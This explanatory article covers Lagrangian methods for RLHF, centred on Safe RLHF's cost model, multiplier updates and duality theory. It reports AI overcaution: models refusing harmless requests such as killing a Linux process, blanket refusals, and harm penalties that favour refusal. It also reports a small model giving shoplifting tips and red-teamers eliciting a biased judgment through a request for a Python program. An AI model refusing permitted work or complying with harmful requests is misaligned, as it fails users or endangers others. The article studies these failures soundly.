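# Lagrangian methods that adapt the harmlessness penalty in RLHF

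## Harmful answers, needless refusals and a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Lagrangian methods for RLHF train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm, averaged over the model's answers, below a threshold that the developers set. They penalize harmful answers, increasing the penalty's weight during training while the average exceeds the threshold and reducing it once the average drops below. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave the method the form that later work builds on.

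### Two errors

A model that takes questions from the public can fail in two opposite ways. One is harmful compliance, or giving real help with a harmful request. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. When asked "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?", it advised distracting employees, dressing inconspicuously and planning an escape route.

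The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who types "i want to know how to kill linux process". Killing a process means stopping a program, but an early chat model answered that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as lexically unsafe but semantically safe.

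A model could eliminate harmful compliance by answering every prompt with "I can't answer that", but it would then decline every legitimate request too. Some early models came fairly close. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They adjusted by hand the balance that a Lagrangian method is supposed to adjust automatically. The company's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes evasive replies as "completely harmless" but still treats them as a defect.

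Any fair test therefore needs both safe and harmful prompts. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, and a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on those. *OR-Bench* (2024) includes 600 toxic prompts as well as 80,000 prompts likely to trigger over-refusal. It also warns that refusal is a "false binary", since a model can often respond without refusing and without providing anything dangerous. For example, when Ji and colleagues asked their safety-trained model how to get rid of homeless people, it wrote about housing, health services and job training.

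Lambert says over-refusal has become less prominent since 2023, as developers narrowed the set of harms they train against. He also cautions against blaming the training algorithm alone, because developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to a deployed model also affect refusals. Over-refusal still draws complaints, however. In *I used to love Claude*, technology columnist Grush (2026) writes that the latest models behind Anthropic's chatbot often take his requests for something more nefarious than they are.

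### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on example questions and answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the response the person preferred and y_l for the other one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a score R and that the chance of a person preferring y_w depends on the gap between the two scores:

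$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over one with an equal score, and about an 88% chance if it leads by two points. Developers train a network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)) over all the pairs.

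This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score changes none of the probabilities. That is fine for ranking answers, but a limit such as "below zero" is meaningless on a scale with no fixed zero. Safe RLHF addresses this by also training its harm score on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

Next comes the policy step. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt, and the aim is to raise its average score:

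$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), so it is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger coefficient β keeps them closer together. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. The KL penalty doesn't itself discourage harm, because staying close to a reference model that gives dangerous advice preserves that advice.

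Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for the policy step, and Safe RLHF uses it. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value function, predicts the score that the policy can expect, and the difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage, A. PPO makes the words of a response more probable when A is positive and less probable when it is negative. To stop one batch from moving the model too far, PPO tracks the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each word and maximizes

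$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε set to 0.2, for instance, a batch stops pushing up the probability of a well-scored word once that probability has risen by 20%. Because the policy keeps generating new responses, a network that scores harm can score them too, which provides the running average of harm needed to adjust the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the sampling. It relies on the fact that the policy-step problem above has an exact solution, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Solving this for R gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that involves nothing but the policy's own probabilities:

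$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training then makes preferred responses more probable, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones. This takes less memory and computation than full RLHF (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025). But standard DPO trains on stored pairs and generates no responses, so it has no running average of harm to compare with a limit.

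### A fixed weight or a limit

A single preference label combines judgments about helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". A full answer is more helpful, in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who must pick one winner has to decide which matters more, and the label doesn't record how they decided. The alternative is to ask for separate rankings of helpfulness and harm and train two networks, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A positive cost means the response is unsafe, and a negative cost means it is safe.

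Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't remove the conflict between them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on a mixture. The harmlessness-only models did best overall on the harmlessness tests, except on tasks where a proper answer was better than a refusal. So a learned harm score may favor refusals even before any penalty is applied.

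Developers can combine the two scores by choosing a fixed weight ν before training and maximizing E[R − νC], which Safe RLHF calls reward shaping. They can instead set a limit b on the expected cost and maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b. The KL penalty applies in both cases.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that training could produce only these three policies:

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
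|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 10 | 4 |
| Answers most things, declines harmful requests | 7 | −1 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | −5 |

With a fixed weight ν, values below 0.6 select the policy that answers every request, including harmful ones, and values above 1.5 select blanket refusal. Only values in between select the sensible policy, and nobody knows that range in advance because the scores come from learned networks and have arbitrary units. A limit of b = 0 rules out the policy that answers everything and selects the more helpful of the other two. Once a policy meets the limit, making it more harmless does not improve the objective, which is the main reason to hope that a limit avoids blanket refusal.

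Still, ν = 1 would have picked the same policy, so a developer who can try several weights may do just as well. A limit on average cost also lets some harmful answers through if safe answers elsewhere offset them. For example, using the first policy for one prompt in five and the second for the rest gives an average cost of exactly zero and an average reward of 7.6, which is higher than with the second policy alone.

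The mathematics of such limits comes from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of an agent whose actions earn a reward and incur one or more costs. The task is to find the policy that earns the highest expected reward while keeping each expected cost within a given threshold. For a chatbot, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action, so the expected cost is the average cost of a response.

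The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge for the cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the Lagrange multiplier λ as the "price" of violating a constraint. The policy maximizes R − λC, just as it would with a fixed weight, while the price follows the violations:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - b)\big)$$

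where α is a step size. In the example, λ starts at zero and the policy that answers everything looks best. Its average cost of 4 is over the limit, so λ climbs. Above 0.6 the second policy becomes the better choice. Its average cost of −1 is under the limit, so λ comes back down, and the cycle repeats around 0.6. That figure really is a price, since moving from the first policy to the second gives up 3 points of reward to avoid 5 points of cost. The example also shows how things can go wrong. The multiplier need not settle, and with large enough steps it could jump past 1.5, where refusing everything becomes the best available policy.

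### From simulated robots to chatbots

Kushwaha and colleagues trace the CMDP to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. Researchers later tested constrained learning mostly on simulated robots. One task in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) rewards a two-legged runner for speed but sets a speed limit. In another, a moving point collects apples while avoiding bombs. Both tasks draw on earlier experiments, including those of Achiam and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed constrained policy optimization, which doesn't use a Lagrangian penalty.

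PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier, dates from 2019. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) credits it to Ray and colleagues, who also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments where robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes. The same paper notes that by 2020 Stooke and colleagues had proposed a modified multiplier update to deal with oscillation, so the problem was known before anyone tried the method on a chatbot. When *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) set an expected cost limit of 25 in Safety Gym, the simulator could count violations directly. With a language model, another network has to estimate how harmful each response is.

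*BeaverTails*, by Ji and colleagues at Peking University, reported the first results for a language model, though the paper is chiefly about a dataset. Annotators labeled 333,963 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on about 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness rankings, which casts some doubt on any fine-grained harm score. Using an earlier release with about 30,000 pairs, the team trained a reward model and a cost model, then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with PPO-Lagrangian.

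GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained with PPO-Lagrangian to the original Alpaca-7B 85.57% of the time for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness. Ordinary PPO, trained on a single ranking that mixed the two qualities, had win rates of 65.07% and 68.64%. The multiplier may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs also used different labels. An adjustable penalty depends on the quality of the harm score it acts on. When Ji and colleagues kept PPO-Lagrangian but replaced the cost model with the average output of 14 harm classifiers, the harmlessness win rate fell to 59.07%, below that of ordinary PPO.

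In *Safe RLHF*, released by the same group that year, Dai and colleagues took Alpaca-7B through three rounds of data collection and training, and compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights. They argue that fixed weights risk overemphasizing one goal over the other, and that a multiplier that responds quickly to changes in harm avoids this.

Whether the limit reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals has to be tested. Developers must choose the limit, b, in the units of a learned score, and it isn't obvious how much harm a given value allows. The multiplier may settle during a real training run, or it may keep oscillating. A cost model that rates every refusal as safe might push a model toward blanket refusal even with the limit. And where judges do find a trained model more helpful and less harmful, the improvement may come from the adjustable penalty, or from better data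 and the separate cost model.

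## How Safe RLHF trains a model and updates the penalty

Dai and colleagues ran Safe RLHF in three rounds. In each round, they collected answers from the current model, paid annotators to judge them, trained a reward model and a cost model on the judgments, and then trained the policy using both. That policy became the starting point and the reference model for the next round, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved within each round but not across all three. The rounds produced models named Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

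### Labels and rankings

Each round used roughly 5,000 prompts, of which about 1,500 were unrelated to safety. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. For instance, Beaver-v1 gave no harmful answer when asked directly for a judgment about race and public office, but it could comply when asked for a Python program that made the judgment.

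Annotators received three to six different responses to each prompt. They labeled each response as safe or unsafe, then compared every pair of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A prompt with six responses therefore produced 15 pairs.

A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
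- violence and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behavior, such as lying or cheating
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

Some of these categories are very broad. An annotator who reads "controversial topics and politics" strictly could mark a useful answer about an election as unsafe, and the cost model would learn from that label. But the label applies to the question and answer together, so a harmless reply to a harmful question is labeled safe.

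Safe RLHF follows the annotation method that Ji and colleagues used for *BeaverTails*. Annotators rank responses for helpfulness without considering safety. When they rank for harmlessness, they must place every safe response above every unsafe one, so that the ranking is consistent with the safety labels.

Dai and colleagues got somewhat more consistent data by asking about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. They still disagreed about a third of the time, which adds noise to both scores.

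### A cost scale with a fixed zero

The cost model is a copy of LLaMA-7B, the base model beneath Alpaca, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its training loss has two parts. Let y_w be the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

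The pairwise term is the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary reward modeling, except that the more harmful response counts as the winner, so the loss pushes its score above that of the less harmful one. The label term pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer a cost of 3 and a refusal a cost of 1. The harmful answer correctly has the higher cost, so the pairwise loss is only about 0.13. But the refusal is labeled safe and has a positive cost, which adds about 1.31 to the loss. This added term pushes the refusal's cost below zero, while the pairwise term alone would push it down only weakly.

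Dai and colleagues justify the label term with an imaginary response y_0 that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y_0 is σ(C(x, y) − 0) = σ(C(x, y)). Labeling y unsafe or safe is then equivalent to judging it more or less harmful than y_0. The formula uses only the cost of y_0, so nobody has to write the response itself.

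If the label term were used alone, C would be the log-odds that an annotator calls the response unsafe, and a cost of 2 would mean a probability of about 88%. So a high cost partly reflects a high predicted probability that the response is unsafe, which isn't the same as how much damage it could do. A mild insult and bomb-making instructions get the same "unsafe" label, and the pairwise term compares only responses to the same prompt.

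In the conference version of the paper, Dai and colleagues show why the label term is necessary by training a harm score on the first round's data with only the pairwise term. The score predicted 69.5% of the harmlessness preferences but just 55.4% of the safety labels. No other cutoff would have helped much, because the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped almost entirely, as one would expect from a loss that doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a given prompt. With the label term, the first-round cost model predicted 74.47% of the preferences and 95.62% of the labels. Label accuracy was lower in the later rounds, at 84.54% and 85.88%, so those cost models put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero.

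*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) later compared the zero point with human judgment more directly. Annotators graded responses on a safety scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and the study compared their grades with the scores of a newer cost model. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the scale's cutoff for unsafe responses. The newer dataset has 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, from minor to severe, which the original labels lacked.

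### From every response to the average

The constraint that Dai and colleagues first write down is strict: C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so some harmful response nearly always remains possible. They replace it with a limit on the average:

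$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The threshold is b = −d, so J_C is the average cost minus the threshold. In the authors' conference slides, d is a setting "to overshoot the constraint", meaning that a positive d requires the average cost to be at least d below zero, to make up for the looser form of the limit. The team set b to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

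The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without an explicit constraint:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C is positive and raising λ can make the bracket arbitrarily large, so that policy cannot be the solution as long as some policy meets the limit. If J_C is negative, the bracket is largest at λ = 0, where only the reward matters. Solving the inner problem fully after each policy step would make λ jump between zero and infinity, so Safe RLHF alternates small steps on the policy with small steps on λ.

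### The policy step

The reward and cost models score only complete responses. PPO works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so every token gets a reward and a cost of zero except the last, which gets the full scores R and C. The KL penalty applies at each token. Safe RLHF charges half of it to the reward and half to the cost:

$$\hat r_t = r_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad k_t = -\log\frac{\pi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)}$$

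where π(a_t) is the probability of token a_t given the prompt and the tokens before it. PPO then estimates one advantage from the rewards and another from the costs. Each goes into its own clipped loss, L_R or L_C, which is the negative of the PPO objective for that advantage. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big]$$

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight. At λ = 0.5 the reward gets two thirds, and at λ = 9 it gets a tenth. Without the division, a multiplier of 9 would make the cost part of the update nine times as large, and the policy could change abruptly. *SoNIC* (2024), which trains robots to move through crowds, uses the same division and gives stability and convergence as the reasons. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation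 for a general library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, omits the division and writes the objective as reward minus λ times cost.

The division explains the odd treatment of the KL penalty. Ignoring PPO's clipping, the score that the policy maximizes is

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The KL term keeps the same weight, β/2, whatever the value of λ. If the whole KL penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1+λ), so it would be weakest when a high λ was pushing the policy hardest.

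As λ grows, however, the combined score approaches the negative of the cost plus a fixed KL term, so further increases change little. Raising λ from 9 to 99, for example, increases the cost's share of the weight only from 90% to 99%. In a textbook Lagrangian with a fixed KL penalty, by contrast, a larger λ keeps increasing the penalty on harm relative to everything else. In Safe RLHF, if the policy can't meet the threshold with nearly all the weight on cost, a larger λ won't get it there unless the developers also reduce β.

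The two versions of the paper differ in the size of the KL penalty. The 2023 version splits it evenly between the reward and the cost, as above. In the version published at a 2024 conference, Dai and colleagues apply the full β to both, which doubles the constant weight. Both versions list β = 0.1, so anyone reproducing the work has to choose between an effective coefficient of 0.05 and one of 0.1.

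The printed losses also have a problem with clipping. PPO takes the smaller of two values, which works for a quantity the policy should maximize. The paper uses the same formula for the cost, which the policy should minimize, so the clipping has the opposite effect. With a clip range of 0.1, updates on a batch keep lowering a harmful token's probability even after it has halved, but stop if it has risen by more than 10%. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping avoids this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian this way, subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and putting the result into the usual PPO objective.

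The policy step also includes supervised training on the Alpaca instruction data. RLHF teams often use the model's pretraining data for this, but Dai and colleagues didn't have access to LLaMA's. The supervised loss has its own weight, γ, and isn't divided by 1 + λ, so its strength doesn't depend on the multiplier either.

### The multiplier step

After updating the policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

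$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

J_C is again the average cost minus the threshold, and α is the multiplier's learning rate. Since the average over all prompts and responses is unknown, Dai and colleagues estimate it with a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs. This smooths out random variation between batches but makes the estimate slower to reflect changes. The estimate uses only the cost model's scores, not the share of the KL penalty that the policy step adds to the cost.

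If λ = 0.5, α = 0.04, and the average cost is 2 points above the threshold, the update adds 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04 to ln λ. The new multiplier is 0.5 × e^0.04, or about 0.52, which raises the cost's share of the policy loss from 33.3% to 34.2%.

Working with the logarithm guarantees that λ stays positive, because the exponential of any number is positive. But it also makes the size of each step depend heavily on where λ already is. For small steps,

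$$\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k \approx \alpha\,\lambda_k^2\,J_C$$

One factor of λ comes from differentiating λJ_C with respect to ln λ, and the other from converting the change in ln λ back into a change in λ. A multiplier of 0.1 is 20 times smaller than a multiplier of 2, so its step is about 400 times smaller for the same violation. Relative to its size, it grows about 20 times more slowly.

The standard additive rule, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives with a floor at zero and no upper limit, takes a step of αJ_C whatever the value of λ. Here are both rules after a single update with α = 0.04 and J_C = 2:

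| Multiplier before | After Safe RLHF's update | After the additive update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.347 | 2.08 |

The two rules change λ by nearly the same amount at λ = 1, but Safe RLHF's update is slower below that value and faster above it. If the violation stayed at 2 points, Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule would need about 114 updates to raise λ from 0.1 to 1, while the additive rule would need 12. If λ has decayed over a long period of safe answers, the model could therefore produce harmful ones for quite a while before the penalty grew large enough to curb them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a general weakness of the approach, since the policy violates its constraint when λ reacts too slowly.

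λ also decays slowly, which partly offsets the problem. With the average cost 2 points below the threshold, λ would take about 110 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1, and it would never reach zero. Under the additive rule, it would reach zero in 13 updates, leaving the policy with no harm penalty until the next violation. Whether Safe RLHF benefits from always keeping at least a small penalty depends on how long the model spends under the threshold and how suddenly harmful answers return.

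When λ is large, the logarithmic rule has the opposite weakness and can raise it too quickly. Starting from λ = 1 with the same constant violation, the multiplier passes 2 after seven updates and 60 after fourteen, and the fifteenth takes it above 8,000. A real policy would normally become less harmful long before then, and dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps from growing out of control. But if the policy can't meet the limit, λ keeps growing because the formula doesn't cap it.

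### Settings for the three rounds

Since the multiplier moves so slowly when it is small, its starting value matters. Dai and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier λ₀ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PPO clip range ε | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supervised loss weight γ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
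| Policy learning rate | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training epochs | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first and third rounds began with equal weight on reward and cost, while the second began with two thirds of the weight on reward. The multiplier also changed a quarter as fast in the first round as in the other two. Under a 2-point violation, doubling it from 1 would take about 26 updates in the first round, compared with seven in the others.

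Experiments with simulated robots usually start the multiplier at a very different value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments, starts it at 0.001 for PPO-Lagrangian, with a learning rate of 0.035, and warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to such settings. Using that starting value in Safe RLHF's formula would make the penalty negligible. With α = 0.04 and a constant violation of 2 points, λ would need more than 12,000 updates to rise from 0.001 to 1. *Safety-Gymnasium* also updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so the two systems' learning rates aren't directly comparable.

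Neither version of the paper gives the length of the moving average or mentions an upper cap on λ or a delay before its updates begin. A long averaging window would make λ respond late. A cap would prevent the runaway growth described above, and a delay would let the average settle before λ started to change. These choices also matter for other researchers who build on the team's public code. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, used that code and the published hyperparameters for its Safe RLHF baseline, but changed the threshold to suit its own models. In 2024, Ji and colleagues trained new models with PPO-Lagrangian on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, using a KL coefficient of 0.02, a clip range of 0.2 and a supervised weight of 16. Their list of settings doesn't include a starting value or learning rate for the multiplier.

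The later *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps most of the PPO setup but replaces the adaptive multiplier update with a fixed penalty.

The original project was expensive for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the conference version, Dai and colleagues put the cost at about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment. Each round took about three weeks of labeling and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training.

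The same version describes a final selection step that the equations omit. To avoid over-optimizing the learned scores, the team chose among copies of the model saved at different points in each run, using human judgments on a small test set along with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. They applied the same selection to the methods they compared with Safe RLHF, which makes the comparison fairer. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in the finished Beaver models therefore depends partly on this choice, as well as on the multiplier.

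## Theory: what a learned multiplier adds to a fixed weight

If the multiplier settles during training, it settles at some number, and developers who knew that number in advance could have used it as a fixed weight from the first step. In theory they would have ended up with the same model, provided that the objective includes a KL penalty and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. The min-max problem that Dai and colleagues print has no KL term, which enters only through the training rewards. Later theoretical papers put it in the objective:

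$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

The Lagrangian subtracts λ times the excess cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-b)$$

### The best policy for a given weight

For a fixed λ, the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its net score, R − λC:

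$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big((R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential over the reference model's responses to x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula behind DPO with R − λC in place of R. To see why it is optimal, substitute it into the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the policy. For a single prompt, this gives

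$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-\lambda C] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π_λ are the same. So π_λ is the unique best policy for that λ.

The formula multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one response rather than another by exp((ΔR − λΔC)/β), where ΔR and ΔC are the differences in reward and cost between the two responses. If a harmful answer has a cost 2 points higher than a refusal and β is 0.1, raising λ by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal by e⁻², or about 0.14.

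Reweighting can't create a response that the reference model never gives. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) therefore assumes that the reference model gives every response some minimum probability, which can be tiny. With β = 0.1, a refusal that the reference model gives once in a billion tries becomes as likely as the usual answer if its net score is only about 2.1 points higher. However, a training run that learns from sampled responses might never sample that refusal.

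### A function of the weight alone

Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, which depends only on λ:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \lambda b$$

Huang, Li and colleagues derived this formula for constrained RLHF in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). Since Z_λ is an average over the reference model's responses, researchers can estimate g from stored responses without training anything. Some methods use this estimate to compute the multiplier in advance.

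For any λ, g(λ) is an upper bound on the objective of every policy that meets the limit. Such a policy has E[C] ≤ b, so the last term of the Lagrangian cannot lower its objective, and g(λ) is the Lagrangian's highest value over all policies. The minimum of g, reached at λ*, is therefore the tightest of these bounds.

The slope of g has a simple form, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives along with the curvature:

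$$g'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(C)\big]$$

A step down this slope adds α(E[C] − b) to λ, which is the additive multiplier update. This equivalence holds only if the policy reaches its optimum for each λ before λ changes. Safe RLHF takes only a small policy step between λ updates, so it measures the cost of a policy that has not yet reached that optimum.

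The curvature of g is never negative, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. For the same reason, the average cost of π_λ never increases as λ rises.

Slater's condition guarantees that a finite λ* exists, but not that it is unique. The condition requires at least one policy with an average cost strictly below b. A policy that always refuses would often qualify, if refusals have low enough cost scores. If a policy's average cost is below b by an amount s, then g(λ) is at least that policy's objective plus λs. This lower bound grows with λ, so g reaches its minimum at a finite value. Under the same condition, the minimum of g equals the best objective that a policy within the limit can achieve, a result called strong duality.

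The optimal multiplier λ* is unique only if the cost varies between responses to the same prompt, because otherwise the policy couldn't affect the average cost. Huang and colleagues estimated g using Safe RLHF's first-round cost model and 128 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The estimated g curved clearly around its minimum, and gradient descent starting from λ = 1 approached λ* quickly.

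At the optimum, λ*(E[C] − b) = 0, a property called complementary slackness. Either the average cost is exactly at the limit b, or the multiplier is zero because the most helpful policy is already safe enough. When the limit binds, λ* is the rate at which the best achievable objective would improve if developers loosened b slightly.

### Why one weight is enough

If λ* is above zero, π_λ* has an average cost of exactly b, so its excess cost is zero and its Lagrangian equals its objective. Any other policy that meets the limit has a lower Lagrangian at λ*, because π_λ* is the best policy for that weight. The other policy's objective is no higher than its Lagrangian, because the cost term is either zero or a bonus for being under the limit. So π_λ* has a higher objective than every other policy that meets the limit. A developer would get the same policy by fixing the weight at λ* and maximizing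 E[R − λ*C] with the same KL penalty.

An adaptive multiplier therefore finds the right weight, but it doesn't produce policies that no fixed weight could. If it beats every fixed weight tried in an experiment, a likely reason is that none of them was close enough to λ*. Other possible reasons are the limits of the network, incomplete training or a mismatch in the KL penalty.

An invented example with one prompt illustrates how precise the weight may have to be. The model can comply, with a reward of 1 and a cost of +1, or refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The reference model does each half the time, β is 0.1 and the threshold b is −0.6. If p is the chance of complying, the average cost is 2p − 1, so p can be at most 20%. The closed-form policy gives

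$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1-2\lambda}{0.1}\right)$$

Setting p to 0.2 requires (1 − 2λ)/0.1 = −ln 4, so λ* ≈ 0.57.

| Weight λ | Chance of complying | Average cost | Dual function g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.931 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.200 |
| 0.57 | 20% | −0.60 | 0.181 |
| 0.6 | 12% | −0.76 | 0.183 |
| 0.7 | 2% | −0.96 | 0.213 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | −1.00 | 0.331 |

The dual function is lowest at a multiplier of 0.57, as it should be, and its value there is 0.181. The policy at that multiplier has an average reward of 0.2 and a KL penalty of about 0.019, so its objective is also 0.181 and the bound is exact.

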